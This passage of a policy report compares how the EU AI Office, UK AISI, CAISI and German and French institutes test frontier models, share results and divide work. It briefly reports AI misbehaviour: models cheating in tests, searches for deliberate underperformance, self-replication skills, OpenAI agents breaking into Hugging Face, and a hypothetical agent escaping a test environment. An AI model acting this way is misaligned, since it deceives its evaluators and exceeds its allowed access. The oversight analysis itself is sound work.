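In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to an apprentice. By the time of the report, the best models completed 50%, and one had completed some tasks that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. UK AISI thought models unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions, because they struggled with the later stages.

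The institute also looked for signs that models were deliberately doing badly in tests. It searched more than 2,700 records of past test runs and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. The search relied largely on what models wrote, so it could have missed a model that underperformed on purpose without writing so.

Such trends need frequent updates. The December report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, UK AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later outperformed that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the tests could no longer measure their limits well. Only six tasks in the tests would take a human expert eight hours or more, so the institute began to develop harder ones.

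UK AISI also monitors open-weight models, which it can download and test without the developer's agreement. In July 2026 it found that a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the most advanced models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. A dangerous ability that a company keeps behind safeguards may therefore appear within about half a year in an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

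The British government uses the *Trends Report* to inform policy and guide its work with developers. The report doesn't name the models or companies in its results, so the AI Office could learn from it that some safeguards failed within minutes, but would have to find out for itself whose they were.

### Which tasks overlap

The AI Office and an institute duplicate work when they run the same test for the same purpose. They can also study the same danger to make different decisions. The table compares the AI Office, UK AISI and CAISI on five tasks. "Government remit" means that the government gave the institute the task, but no law compels companies to take part.

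| Body | Legal basis | Source of access | Who receives the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluating models** | | | | |
| AI Office | AI Act, Article 92 | Binding Commission decision | The Commission | Corrective orders; proceedings and fines |
| UK AISI | Government remit | Voluntary agreements; open weights | Developer and government; the public in part | Voluntary repairs; security advice |
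| CAISI | Government remit | Voluntary agreements | Developer and US agencies | Voluntary repairs |
| **Monitoring risks** | | | | |
| AI Office | AI Act | Providers' notifications and answers; qualified alerts | The Commission | Further questions or an evaluation |
| UK AISI | Government remit | Its own tests of many models | Government, foreign partners, the public | Policy and security advice |
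| CAISI | Government remit | Voluntary agreements | US agencies | Policy; feedback to developers |
| **Receiving incident reports** | | | | |
| AI Office | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers' duty to report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Requests for information; corrective orders |
| UK AISI | No reporting duty | Developers' choice to share | UK AISI, if a developer informs it | Advice |
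| CAISI | No reporting duty announced | Information-sharing under agreements | CAISI | Voluntary repairs |
| **Writing test standards** | | | | |
| AI Office | AI Act | Work with providers, experts and standards bodies | Providers | Evidence of compliance under the Code; a presumption of compliance under a harmonised standard |
| UK AISI | Government remit | Its own tests; work with industry | Developers, other institutes and governments | Voluntary adoption |
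| CAISI | Government remit | Work with industry | Developers and US agencies | Voluntary adoption |
| **Research** | | | | |
| AI Office | AI Act and Commission decision of 2024 | No right to demand a model for research alone | The Office's own evaluators | Better tests for enforcement |
| UK AISI | Government remit | Voluntary agreements; open weights | Governments, developers and researchers | New test methods and software |
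| CAISI | Government remit | Voluntary agreements | US agencies and developers | New test methods and best practices |

Incident reporting involves little duplication because only the AI Office can rely on a legal duty to report. All three bodies may be interested in the same incident, but UK AISI would mainly want to learn how the model behaved, while the Office would also need to know whether the provider had broken the law.

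Research and monitoring overlap much more. If the AI Office and UK AISI each build a simulated network to find out what the latest models can do, they duplicate each other's work. UK AISI reduces this duplication by publishing its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

When the bodies write standards, the greater danger is that they will give companies different instructions. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute set out its view of technical best practice for developers, and Downing Street has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards. A developer that adopted these voluntarily would still have to comply with the AI Act.

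The clearest duplication in model evaluation is between UK AISI and CAISI, which both test models before release to inform their governments and help developers. They have sometimes avoided it by testing models together. In 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026, they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

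Duplication of model evaluations between UK AISI and the AI Office is still mostly hypothetical, because the Office has not publicly used its power to evaluate a model. If it did, it might need to run an attack much like the one on the simulated network "The Last Ones". The Office would be testing to enforce the AI Act, but building the network and running the attempts could cost just as much.

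## The case for the EU testing models itself

The Commission would find it much easier to defend a test it had designed itself in court than one that UK AISI or CAISI had already run, although relying on their tests could save the EU money. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can challenge the order in court. The Commission would then have to explain which version of the model the testers used, how the test worked and why the result matters under the AI Act.

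Another government may also keep its results secret. Suppose CAISI finds, in a classified test, that a model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The US government might not tell the Commission, or might tell it only in confidence. The Commission must show a provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine, so it would struggle to rely on a result it is not allowed to disclose.

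Governments also tend to test for the dangers that worry them most. Much of CAISI's work, for example, concerns national security. An American test of a model's hacking skills would not help the Commission decide whether the same model could manipulate Polish voters.

The Commission also needs to know that the provider has not interfered with the test. In comments on the draft procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) warned that providers could monitor the Commission's tests and adapt their models' behaviour. The final rules let the Commission have logging switched off. If another government ran the test, the Commission would have to trust that government's precautions.

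These arguments mainly concern orders and fines. The Commission can learn about a danger from somebody else's test, and some foreign results may reach it anyway because the Code of Practice requires providers to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators along with their own model report. If a British report described a serious weakness, the Office could run a narrower test to confirm it. The EU therefore needs to be able to check results it may act on, but it doesn't need to repeat every test.

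### The evaluation body planned for 2027

On 7 July 2026, the European Commission promised to build up testing expertise in the EU. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most of the leading organisations that test models for providers before release are outside the EU, and calls for some of this expertise to move inside the EU as "a matter of urgency". The Commission will launch a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity", which must cover cybersecurity. It expects the new body to be operational in 2027, according to its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

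The body would be separate from the AI Office. It would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and warn of new systemic risks. The plan mentions biotechnology as another possible field. The Commission also intends to propose criteria for the external evaluators that providers use under the Code. These would help it judge whether a company had chosen a competent evaluator.

The new body would give providers a European option for the external evaluations that the Code expects. If OpenAI chose it to test a new model, the company could use the results to improve its safeguards and would pass the report to the AI Office. The body could not certify that the model complied with the AI Act, and the European Commission says the body's evaluations will only support compliance.

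The plan therefore meets only part of the case for independent evidence. The provider would normally decide whether to use the body, and the two would presumably have to agree on access and timing. The Commission could gain more control by appointing the body's staff as independent experts for an evaluation under Article 92, where the provider must grant access. The plan does not propose such appointments, which could create a conflict of interest if the same staff had earlier helped the provider comply.

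It is also unclear who would run the body. Under the plan, the body will build on know-how emerging in the member states, presumably including that of the French and German institutes. But the plan does not specify whether they would run it jointly, lend it staff or just exchange methods with it. Its section on the body gives no budget or staff numbers. *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), published by ECO when the plan came out, reports that ECO had asked the Commission for details but had not yet received an answer.

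Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The new body would therefore have to rely on either the providers' consent or the Commission's existing powers.

The same plan includes a testing platform that public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use to find out how well AI models help them defend their own networks. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are due to develop it by the end of 2026. Users would arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The Commission does not intend to use the platform to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

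Part of the motive for the plan is the EU's dependence on foreign decisions. ECO recounts that in June 2026 a White House restriction barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new Claude Fable model. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it at the end of the month. An EU testing body would not have solved that problem, because its staff would also have been foreign nationals, but it could make better use of access once the EU had it.

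### What the member states have proposed

Finland and Estonia went further in a letter that Politico reported shortly before EU leaders met in Dublin in November 2026. They wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their safety and security risks, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted EU arrangements for responding to serious incidents and investment in European models. As reported, the letter leaves open whether the evaluators should work for the AI Office, a new EU body or a group of national institutes.

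ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants a central EU authority to supervise AI. She was responding to criticism that Estonia was late in setting up its own supervision under the AI Act, so her argument concerns AI oversight in general. A central authority would also spare a small country some of the work. Her position does not show that Estonia wants the AI Office to do all the testing of advanced models.

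In an October paper seen by Politico, Hungary called for a team of independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet and give security clearance in advance, caleaeuropeana.ro reports. Clearance would matter if a test involved weapons research or a company's most sensitive secrets. Clearing evaluators in advance could also save time, since a background check that began only after an alert would delay the evaluation.

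Hungary also wants to require independent evaluators inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. On 1 December its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described an EU "Frontier AI Safety Team" (FAST). The team would be involved during development and testing and could slow or stop risky models, according to Bede's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

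Such a team might find problems that a test of the finished model would miss, such as an agent escaping from a test environment months before the company planned to sell the model. But the AI Act would probably not give the EU a right to place a team there. The lawyer Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before sale generally fall outside the Act. Even on the Commission's broader reading, the EU could act only after a model had escaped. Hungary's plan would therefore need a change in the law or the companies' consent. Since most of these companies are American, it might also need the US government's cooperation.

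Tanács wants the EU to push for an international agreement on AI safety. When he and the other digital ministers met on 1 December, several also asked for more international cooperation. Others put more weight on investment and Europe's cyber defences, Newsbomb reports.

Some experts expect Europe to depend on foreign models for a long time. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by experts in a personal capacity without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions, treats guaranteed access to the most advanced AI as crucial. It considers European models too, but focuses on securing access to foreign ones because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. If Europe does remain dependent, it will keep using models whose development it cannot observe, so being able to test them will be more valuable. However, Finland and Estonia also see European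 models as a way to gain influence over AI's future.

#### The Dublin meeting

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) notes that the meeting was informal and that nobody expected major decisions. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned of AI's dangers since leaving Google. They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. None of the published accounts mentions a decision to create an evaluation body or to adopt Hungary's plan.

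António Costa, the president of the European Council, called clear supervision a condition for public trust in AI. He also argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act lets it help shape international safety standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Much of the discussion, however, was about funding European AI and its infrastructure.

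### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The main objection is that the EU cannot test models well. When the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This is close to the 37 officials that tportal reported for the summer of 2026, though the two counts may cover slightly different groups.

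UK AISI is considerably larger. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, and the Associated Press, comparing it with CAISI, put its budget at about $80 million a year. The difference in testing capacity is probably greater than the staff numbers suggest, because UK AISI's scientists can spend most of their time on tests and research, while the AI Office's safety unit also has to read companies' reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal decisions.

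Recruitment has been difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 if it filled every post and nobody left. Virkkunen's later figure of more than 140 suggests that it fell short, though she did not give an exact number.

The Office has nonetheless attracted some well-qualified people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, as the safety unit's first staff member. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Grosse-Holz's move also shows that the EU and Britain compete for some of the same specialists, so hiring by one can take staff from the other.

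Pay is part of the problem. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry salaries, arguing that governments need their own technical staff to carry out any of its recommendations effectively. The EU could afford this for a team of a few hundred people. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, has put the investment needed for Europe's "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more. Ten years of UK AISI's present budget would come to about $800 million, less than 0.2% of that. The greater obstacle may be persuading the Commission to pay a few specialists much more than its other officials.

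#### What contracts and legal access can replace

The AI Office can get some of the expertise it needs from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots, most of them for particular risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. Pisonero Hernández reports that ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Independent experts can carry out evaluations under Article 92.

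Legal access to a model's weights can also save evaluators the hours they would otherwise spend defeating its safeguards before measuring what it can do, though they would still have to test the safeguards on the public version. A small team with the weights may therefore learn more about some dangers than a larger team with only an API.

Even if the Office hires contractors to run tests, its officials must know enough to choose the right test and notice a contractor's mistakes. Because models sometimes cheat in tests, a contractor that reported only the scores could badly mislead the Office. Contractors may also work for the companies they evaluate, or hope to. No contractor can make the legal judgement of whether a provider has done enough to reduce a risk.

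Contracts also do not shorten the legal steps before an evaluation or extend the Commission's powers to models not yet on the market.

With about 40 people in the safety unit, good contractors and deep access, the AI Office could plausibly evaluate a few models a year whose providers' claims it doubts. This would make its enforcement more credible, since companies would not know which claims it might check, but it could not follow every leading model closely or test each one before release. The AI Act leaves most of that testing to the providers, so the Office mainly needs enough specialists of its own to tell when a provider's results are wrong.

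## The case for testing by national institutes

A company may show more of its model to testers who cannot fine it. If OpenAI found that a new model sometimes got round its safeguards, it might want outside help to find out why. Telling an institute without legal powers would carry less risk than telling the AI Office, which could open an investigation. Fox and Leicht (2025) made this argument in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, when Germany still had no institute. They wrote that an advisory body with no regulatory role could more easily build the trust needed for work on security risks.

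This is a reason to keep testing apart from enforcement, but not to make the testers national. The EU could also have a tester without enforcement powers, and the Commission plans to set one up in 2027. The case for national institutes therefore also depends on state secrets and the EU treaties.

Some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, testers need to know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and governments try to keep that knowledge from spreading. Intelligence services also know how hostile hackers operate, and therefore which new abilities would help those hackers most. These services are national and may be reluctant to share what they know with an EU body.

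Without its own institute, Germany would have to rely on the British and American ones to warn it. Fox and Leicht doubt that they would always warn it in time, particularly when a finding mainly concerned their own national interests. They also say that foreign partners need someone in the German government who can understand a warning and decide what to do about it.

### What EU law leaves to the member states

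Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2 of the AI Act accordingly leaves the states' powers in this area unchanged, whichever body they entrust with the work. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Germany therefore doesn't need the Commission's permission to have an institute examine models for threats to the country.

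The AI Office also assesses danger differently from a national government. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by the exposure of any one member state. If a model were unusually good at attacking control software that only German waterworks use, the effect on the EU market might be small, but the German government would still want to know about the threat.

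The exception has limits. A general-purpose model on public sale remains under the Commission's supervision even if an intelligence service also uses it. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. Article 2 also does not give Germany a right to see anyone's model. Germany may test for the same dangers as the AI Office, but it cannot block the Office's tests.

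### Germany's institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute. Anthropic's Mythos had recently found software security holes that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Germany had promised to support such institutes.

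The institute, AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institution that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). The interior and digital ministries share responsibility for it. Its tasks are to:

- assess the risks and opportunities of advanced models for Germany;
- advise the federal government;
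- make the country more resilient to problems with AI;
- cooperate with European and transatlantic partners, and work with international partners towards common standards.

The BSI handles security (protection against attacks and misuse), while BNetzA handles safety (protection against unintended errors). dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* gives a medical AI that overlooks a tumour as an example of an unintended error, but notes that the boundary between safety and security isn't always clear. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was both an unintended error and a cyberattack.

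#### What Bitkom wants

Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, wants Germany to follow the British model as closely as possible. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) proposes an institute that would do research and report to the government, with no regulatory mandate. The institute would concentrate on much the same four dangers as the Code of Practice, including cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Other bodies would continue to handle data protection, consumer protection, employment and AI ethics.

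Bitkom says companies let UK AISI test unreleased models because its expertise produces results they can learn from. It therefore wants the proposed institute to start by hiring a technical head with an international reputation, who could then attract other specialists. It asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but the government would release the money only as the institute hired top people.

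#### Scope, legal form and pay

Pralle and colleagues write that the Council's decision seemed to be mainly about cybersecurity. The August announcement promised a broader remit in a second phase but did not define that remit's limits. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and law enforcement. Pralle and colleagues think uncertainty about the remit will make access to models harder to get. A developer asked for an unreleased model will want to know whether the institute might later move towards regulation.

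They see promise in making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. The main reason is pay, since bodies that depend on federal funding normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is already such a company. A 2023 law lets it make exceptions to the pay rule for compelling reasons and gives it more freedom to carry part of its budget over into the next year. That freedom would suit an institute whose research priorities can change within weeks.

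Making the institute a company would not be enough by itself, because parliament would still have to grant it similar exceptions. It also would not guarantee scientific independence, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that a new government cannot easily redirect the research.

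In October 2026 the German government still had no concrete plans for the long-term organisation, staffing or funding of its AI safety institute, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The following month the Greens proposed turning the institute into a capable and independent testing body. Parliament referred their motion to its committees, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

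#### Its relation to the AI Office

The government says the institute will complement the AI Act's supervisory system without duplicating it, and will not regulate. By early August the institute was already in contact with the AI Office and with its French and British counterparts. Bitkom also wants close coordination with the Office. But in September, Wählisch's open questions still included when the institute would have to involve the AI Office and which tests it would run itself.

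### France's INESIA

France has had an institute since 31 January 2025. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, brings together four existing bodies, according to LNE (2025), which is one of them:

| Member | What it does |
|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Inria | The national research institute for computer science |
| PEReN | A government office that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms |
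| LNE | The national measurement and testing laboratory, with more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by early 2025 |

INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so it cannot fine a company or order it to change a model. The prime minister's general secretariat for defence and national security leads it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, indiplomacy reports. This puts INESIA close to people who handle classified information. According to Bitkom, a German institute set up as a company would need a new law for that.

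The French government's launch announcement assigned INESIA to support the implementation of AI regulation, alongside work on national security risks and the reliability of models. France thus separates testing from regulation less strictly than Bitkom or Pralle and colleagues recommend for Germany. If companies gave INESIA early access anyway, this would count against the claim that they trust only testers with no connection to regulators.

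Few other member states seem to be following. France is the only EU member on Bitkom's June 2026 list of countries with institutes and on Wählisch's list from September. Italy signed the same Seoul statement as Germany but had no institute as of March 2025, according to Fox and Leicht. Spain has a national AI agency, AESIA, but it is a supervisory authority. Finland and Estonia have called for a European capacity instead.

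### Do companies share more with a body that cannot fine them?

The best evidence that national institutes can get access to models sooner than the Commission is that UK AISI tested Mythos Preview while the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic. But UK AISI may have gotten access for other reasons. It had a head start and has a larger technical staff, and Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, where Anthropic is based.

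Germany has not yet had similar success. By late October 2026 the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. ENISA, an EU agency with no enforcement powers over model providers, was already testing Mythos 5 in September. Its access fits the argument for keeping testing and enforcement apart, but it also shows that a tester without enforcement powers doesn't have to be a national body.

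Germany's current arrangement is a poor test of the argument, because both of the institute's founding agencies enforce laws. BNetzA is the country's central authority under the AI Act, and the BSI has powers over information security. Pralle and colleagues warn that companies may withhold information from the institute because BNetzA could use it to ask the Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer. That would be hard to do while those agencies form the core of the institute.

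Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office their evaluators' reports, which could include one from a national institute. The Office might therefore learn from a company what the institute had not passed on, so these companies cannot count on complete secrecy. Keeping the institute separate from enforcement would still protect informal conversations and raw test data that never reached a report.

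Some companies want a German institute. OpenAI declared in Germany's lobby register in August 2026 that it was campaigning for one (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)). This suggests that OpenAI would cooperate with the institute, but a company may also prefer testers who cannot punish it. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that closeness to industry could affect institutes' impartiality. Wählisch explains that an institute may lose access to a company's models if it criticises the company too strongly, and that the company can advertise a government test without revealing the results.

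### Several institutes asking for the same model

If more member states follow Germany, then Germany, France, ENISA and the new EU body could all ask Anthropic for access to the same unreleased model. Each might want its own secure connection, a version with fewer safeguards, and engineers to answer questions. A company that can refuse will probably accept only one or two testers.

The institutes would also compete for staff. Pay for specialists in AI safety has risen by 45% since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite. Five institutes with the budget that Bitkom proposes would cost €375 million a year, nearly five times as much as UK AISI. In the short run, the institutes might spend much of that money outbidding one another for the same people.

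Germany and France would find it difficult to specialise in different dangers, because both can draw on a national cybersecurity agency and would probably want to keep the cybersecurity work. The national security argument also makes specialisation harder. If Germany needs its own institute because other countries may withhold warnings, it can't easily leave all tests for biological weapons to France.

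Specialisation by language is more promising. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language, and testing whether a model can manipulate German voters requires people who know German politics. British or American testers are less likely to do either kind of testing well.

National institutes could also examine models that the AI Office does not supervise. Pralle and colleagues suggest genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model may be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the AI Act. If its developer has published the weights, an institute could test it without asking for access.

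### When only the Commission can act

Suppose the German institute finds that a publicly sold model gives real help with attacks on power stations. German ministries could warn the operators without involving Brussels, and the BSI can issue public warnings about insecure products, as it did about Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2022. But Germany could not use the AI Act to make the provider fix or withdraw the model. Wählisch fears that without a formal process for acting on its evaluations, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

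The institute could pass its findings to the AI Office, but the AI Act does not require safety institutes to do so. Under Article 88, a market surveillance authority such as BNetzA may ask the Commission to use its powers over a general-purpose model if the authority needs this for its own work. An institute outside BNetzA would not have this right. It could still informally tell the AI Office or the scientific panel what it found, and the panel could then decide whether to issue a qualified alert.

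The EU treaties also leave unclear whether a member state must share a serious finding. Member states' general duty to cooperate sincerely with the EU is an argument for sharing it, but Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Germany could therefore withhold some of the most alarming results.

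A duty to pass on every finding would also have a drawback, because companies would then have little reason to treat the institute differently from the AI Office. Germany could reduce this problem by agreeing with developers in advance which findings go to the AI Office. For example, the institute might give a company a fixed period to repair a serious weakness and inform the AI Office only if the company failed to do so. Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software often work this way. The institute could leave classified details out of its warning, since the AI Office would mainly need to know which model and which danger to examine. The Office could then use its own powers to test the model.

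## The case for dividing tasks and sharing results

If the EU, Germany, France and other countries each build their own testing body, there may not be enough skilled people to staff them all. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the most advanced models are getting harder to assess and that the work takes talent, expertise and time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If testers are scarce, governments have good reason to avoid duplicating each other's tests.

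The dangers also cross borders. A jailbreak that a British tester finds will usually work for a criminal in Poland too, because providers tend to sell the same model in both countries.

Governments can also use the same evidence for different decisions. UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview, for example, could inform security advice in Britain and Germany as well as the AI Office's checks on Anthropic. No institution would have to give up powers to share them.

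Companies might also welcome this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects them to prefer some harmonisation between institutes, and suggests that institutes could specialise. For example, one might study how models work internally while another tests how much they teach people about biology that could be misused.

### Four levels of cooperation

Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford, worked out how the AI Office and UK AISI could divide their work. The brief distinguishes four levels of engagement:

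| Level | What the two bodies do | When it suits | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work together on a common problem | Little of the information is sensitive, and the problem is urgent or too big for one body | Standards; international engagement |
| Coordination | Adapt their separate work to each other | Little of the information is sensitive, results must be compatible, and one body has special skills | Developing, running and interpreting model evaluations |
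| Communication | Inform each other, without expecting the other to change what it does | Both gain from shared knowledge, and little of it is sensitive | Risk monitoring; incident reporting |
| Separation | Work independently | Information is sensitive, cooperation costs too much, or priorities differ | National security tests; risk thresholds for local dangers |

Work on standards suits the closest level of cooperation because it involves few secrets and the AI Office and UK AISI would have more influence together. For evaluations, the brief prefers dividing the work. UK AISI might lead on new test methods and the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office works on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation. British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could then help the Office, and help providers show that they comply with the AI Act.

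To make this work, the brief recommends clear policies on who evaluates which systems, regular meetings to interpret results and perhaps a memorandum of understanding between the two bodies. It also suggests they jointly fund researchers who would spend time in both offices.

For risk monitoring and incidents, Thurnherr and colleagues mostly recommend communication, because the two bodies have different missions and may define "incident" differently. They suggest that any reports the bodies exchange come with a guide to each side's definitions.

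The brief lists options at all four levels for nearly every task, so tasks don't divide between the levels as neatly as the table implies. With incidents, for example, the two bodies could build a common registry, agree on compatible definitions or just pass on reports. They would still separately monitor the most sensitive incidents, such as cyberattacks on AI companies. The level therefore depends more on how sensitive the information is than on the task.

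That creates a problem for model evaluations. The brief's list of options limits joint evaluations to models already released, and has each body run separately any tests that need sensitive information or deep access. The framework thus recommends the least sharing before a release, when the AI Office cannot yet demand access itself and might learn the most from UK AISI. But it doesn't rule out sharing at that stage, since the brief also cites Britain's joint pre-release tests with Japan, Singapore and the US as a precedent.

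The brief dates from March 2025, when UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. Thurnherr and colleagues wanted the Office to have a technical unit before joint testing began. Its AI safety unit now seems to meet that condition.

#### When duplication is useful

Sharing results also means sharing mistakes. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If two bodies run independent tests of that quality, the chance that both miss it is

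0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4%. If the second body simply relies on the first one's result, the chance stays at 20%. Real tests are rarely fully independent, because testers read the same research and often use the same software, so a second test would help less than this. But it could still catch an error, and the brief itself suggests that both bodies interpret the same results when a method is uncertain.

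Specialisation carries another risk. If the AI Office had left all cyber testing to UK AISI, it would have had no one to run those tests on new American models in September 2026, when UK AISI temporarily lost access to them. The Office would need to keep some skills even in areas where its partner led.

### Writing results that others can use

A regulator can rely on another body's test only if it knows how that test was run. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues that the EU should specify evaluations, documentation and incident reports precisely enough for regulators in other countries to use them. He sees the three as one process in which evaluations produce claims about a model's risks, documentation lets others check them, and incidents reveal where they were wrong.

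Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a common template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Every summary of an evaluation would then state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested;
- who they were and what access they had;
- how they tried to bring out the model's abilities;
- which statistical methods they used;
- which dangers the tests covered, and their known limitations.

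In UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the newer version completed the simulated attack twice as often as the older one, so a regulator that didn't know which version a report described could badly misjudge the model on sale. The regulator would also need to know how long the testers let each attempt run.

The older version's 3 successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples. Because that range includes 50%, a regulator that wanted to act only if a model succeeded more than half the time would have to ask for more attempts.

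Christoph wants a common way of reporting tests, but he does not want everyone to run the same ones, because different methods can reveal different risks. A regulator in Tokyo could then read the summary of a test, check it against local requirements and commission a new test only if something was missing. This partly answers the worry about shared mistakes, because the regulator could see a test's weaknesses before relying on it.

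He expects companies to adopt the European format worldwide if that costs them less than preparing a separate package for each country. He concedes that countries with ambitions in AI may prefer their own frameworks, even at a higher cost, because they want to build up their own evaluators. Britain, France and Germany could easily be among them, and the AI Office would particularly want their cooperation.

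A template would not create more testers either, and Christoph notes that there are few qualified evaluators. He therefore also wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. He wants it to start work on a simple accreditation process, too, which a newcomer could complete within six months.

Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had sent its safety questions to about ten companies, along with guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation, TVN24 reports. The guidelines may make evaluations of different models easier to compare, but they come from one regulator, and other governments have not agreed to accept evaluations in that format.

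### What governments have agreed

Britain made or renewed several partnerships in 2026. It signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May, described in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In the autumn it renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. On 12 November it signed a statement with Norway, published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares what the governments have announced:

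| Partner | Test methods | Staff exchanges | Coordinated tests | Sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint work on best practice for testing | Possible | None announced | None announced |
| Canada | Regular exchanges on evaluation methods | To be explored | To be explored | Through Five Eyes channels, where appropriate |
| Norway | Sharing of best practice, including on cybersecurity | None announced | None announced | None announced |

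All three cover methods, which are the easiest to share because a government can explain how it builds a simulated network without revealing what any company's model did there. All three also provide for some exchange of knowledge about what advanced models can do, but not necessarily about particular models.

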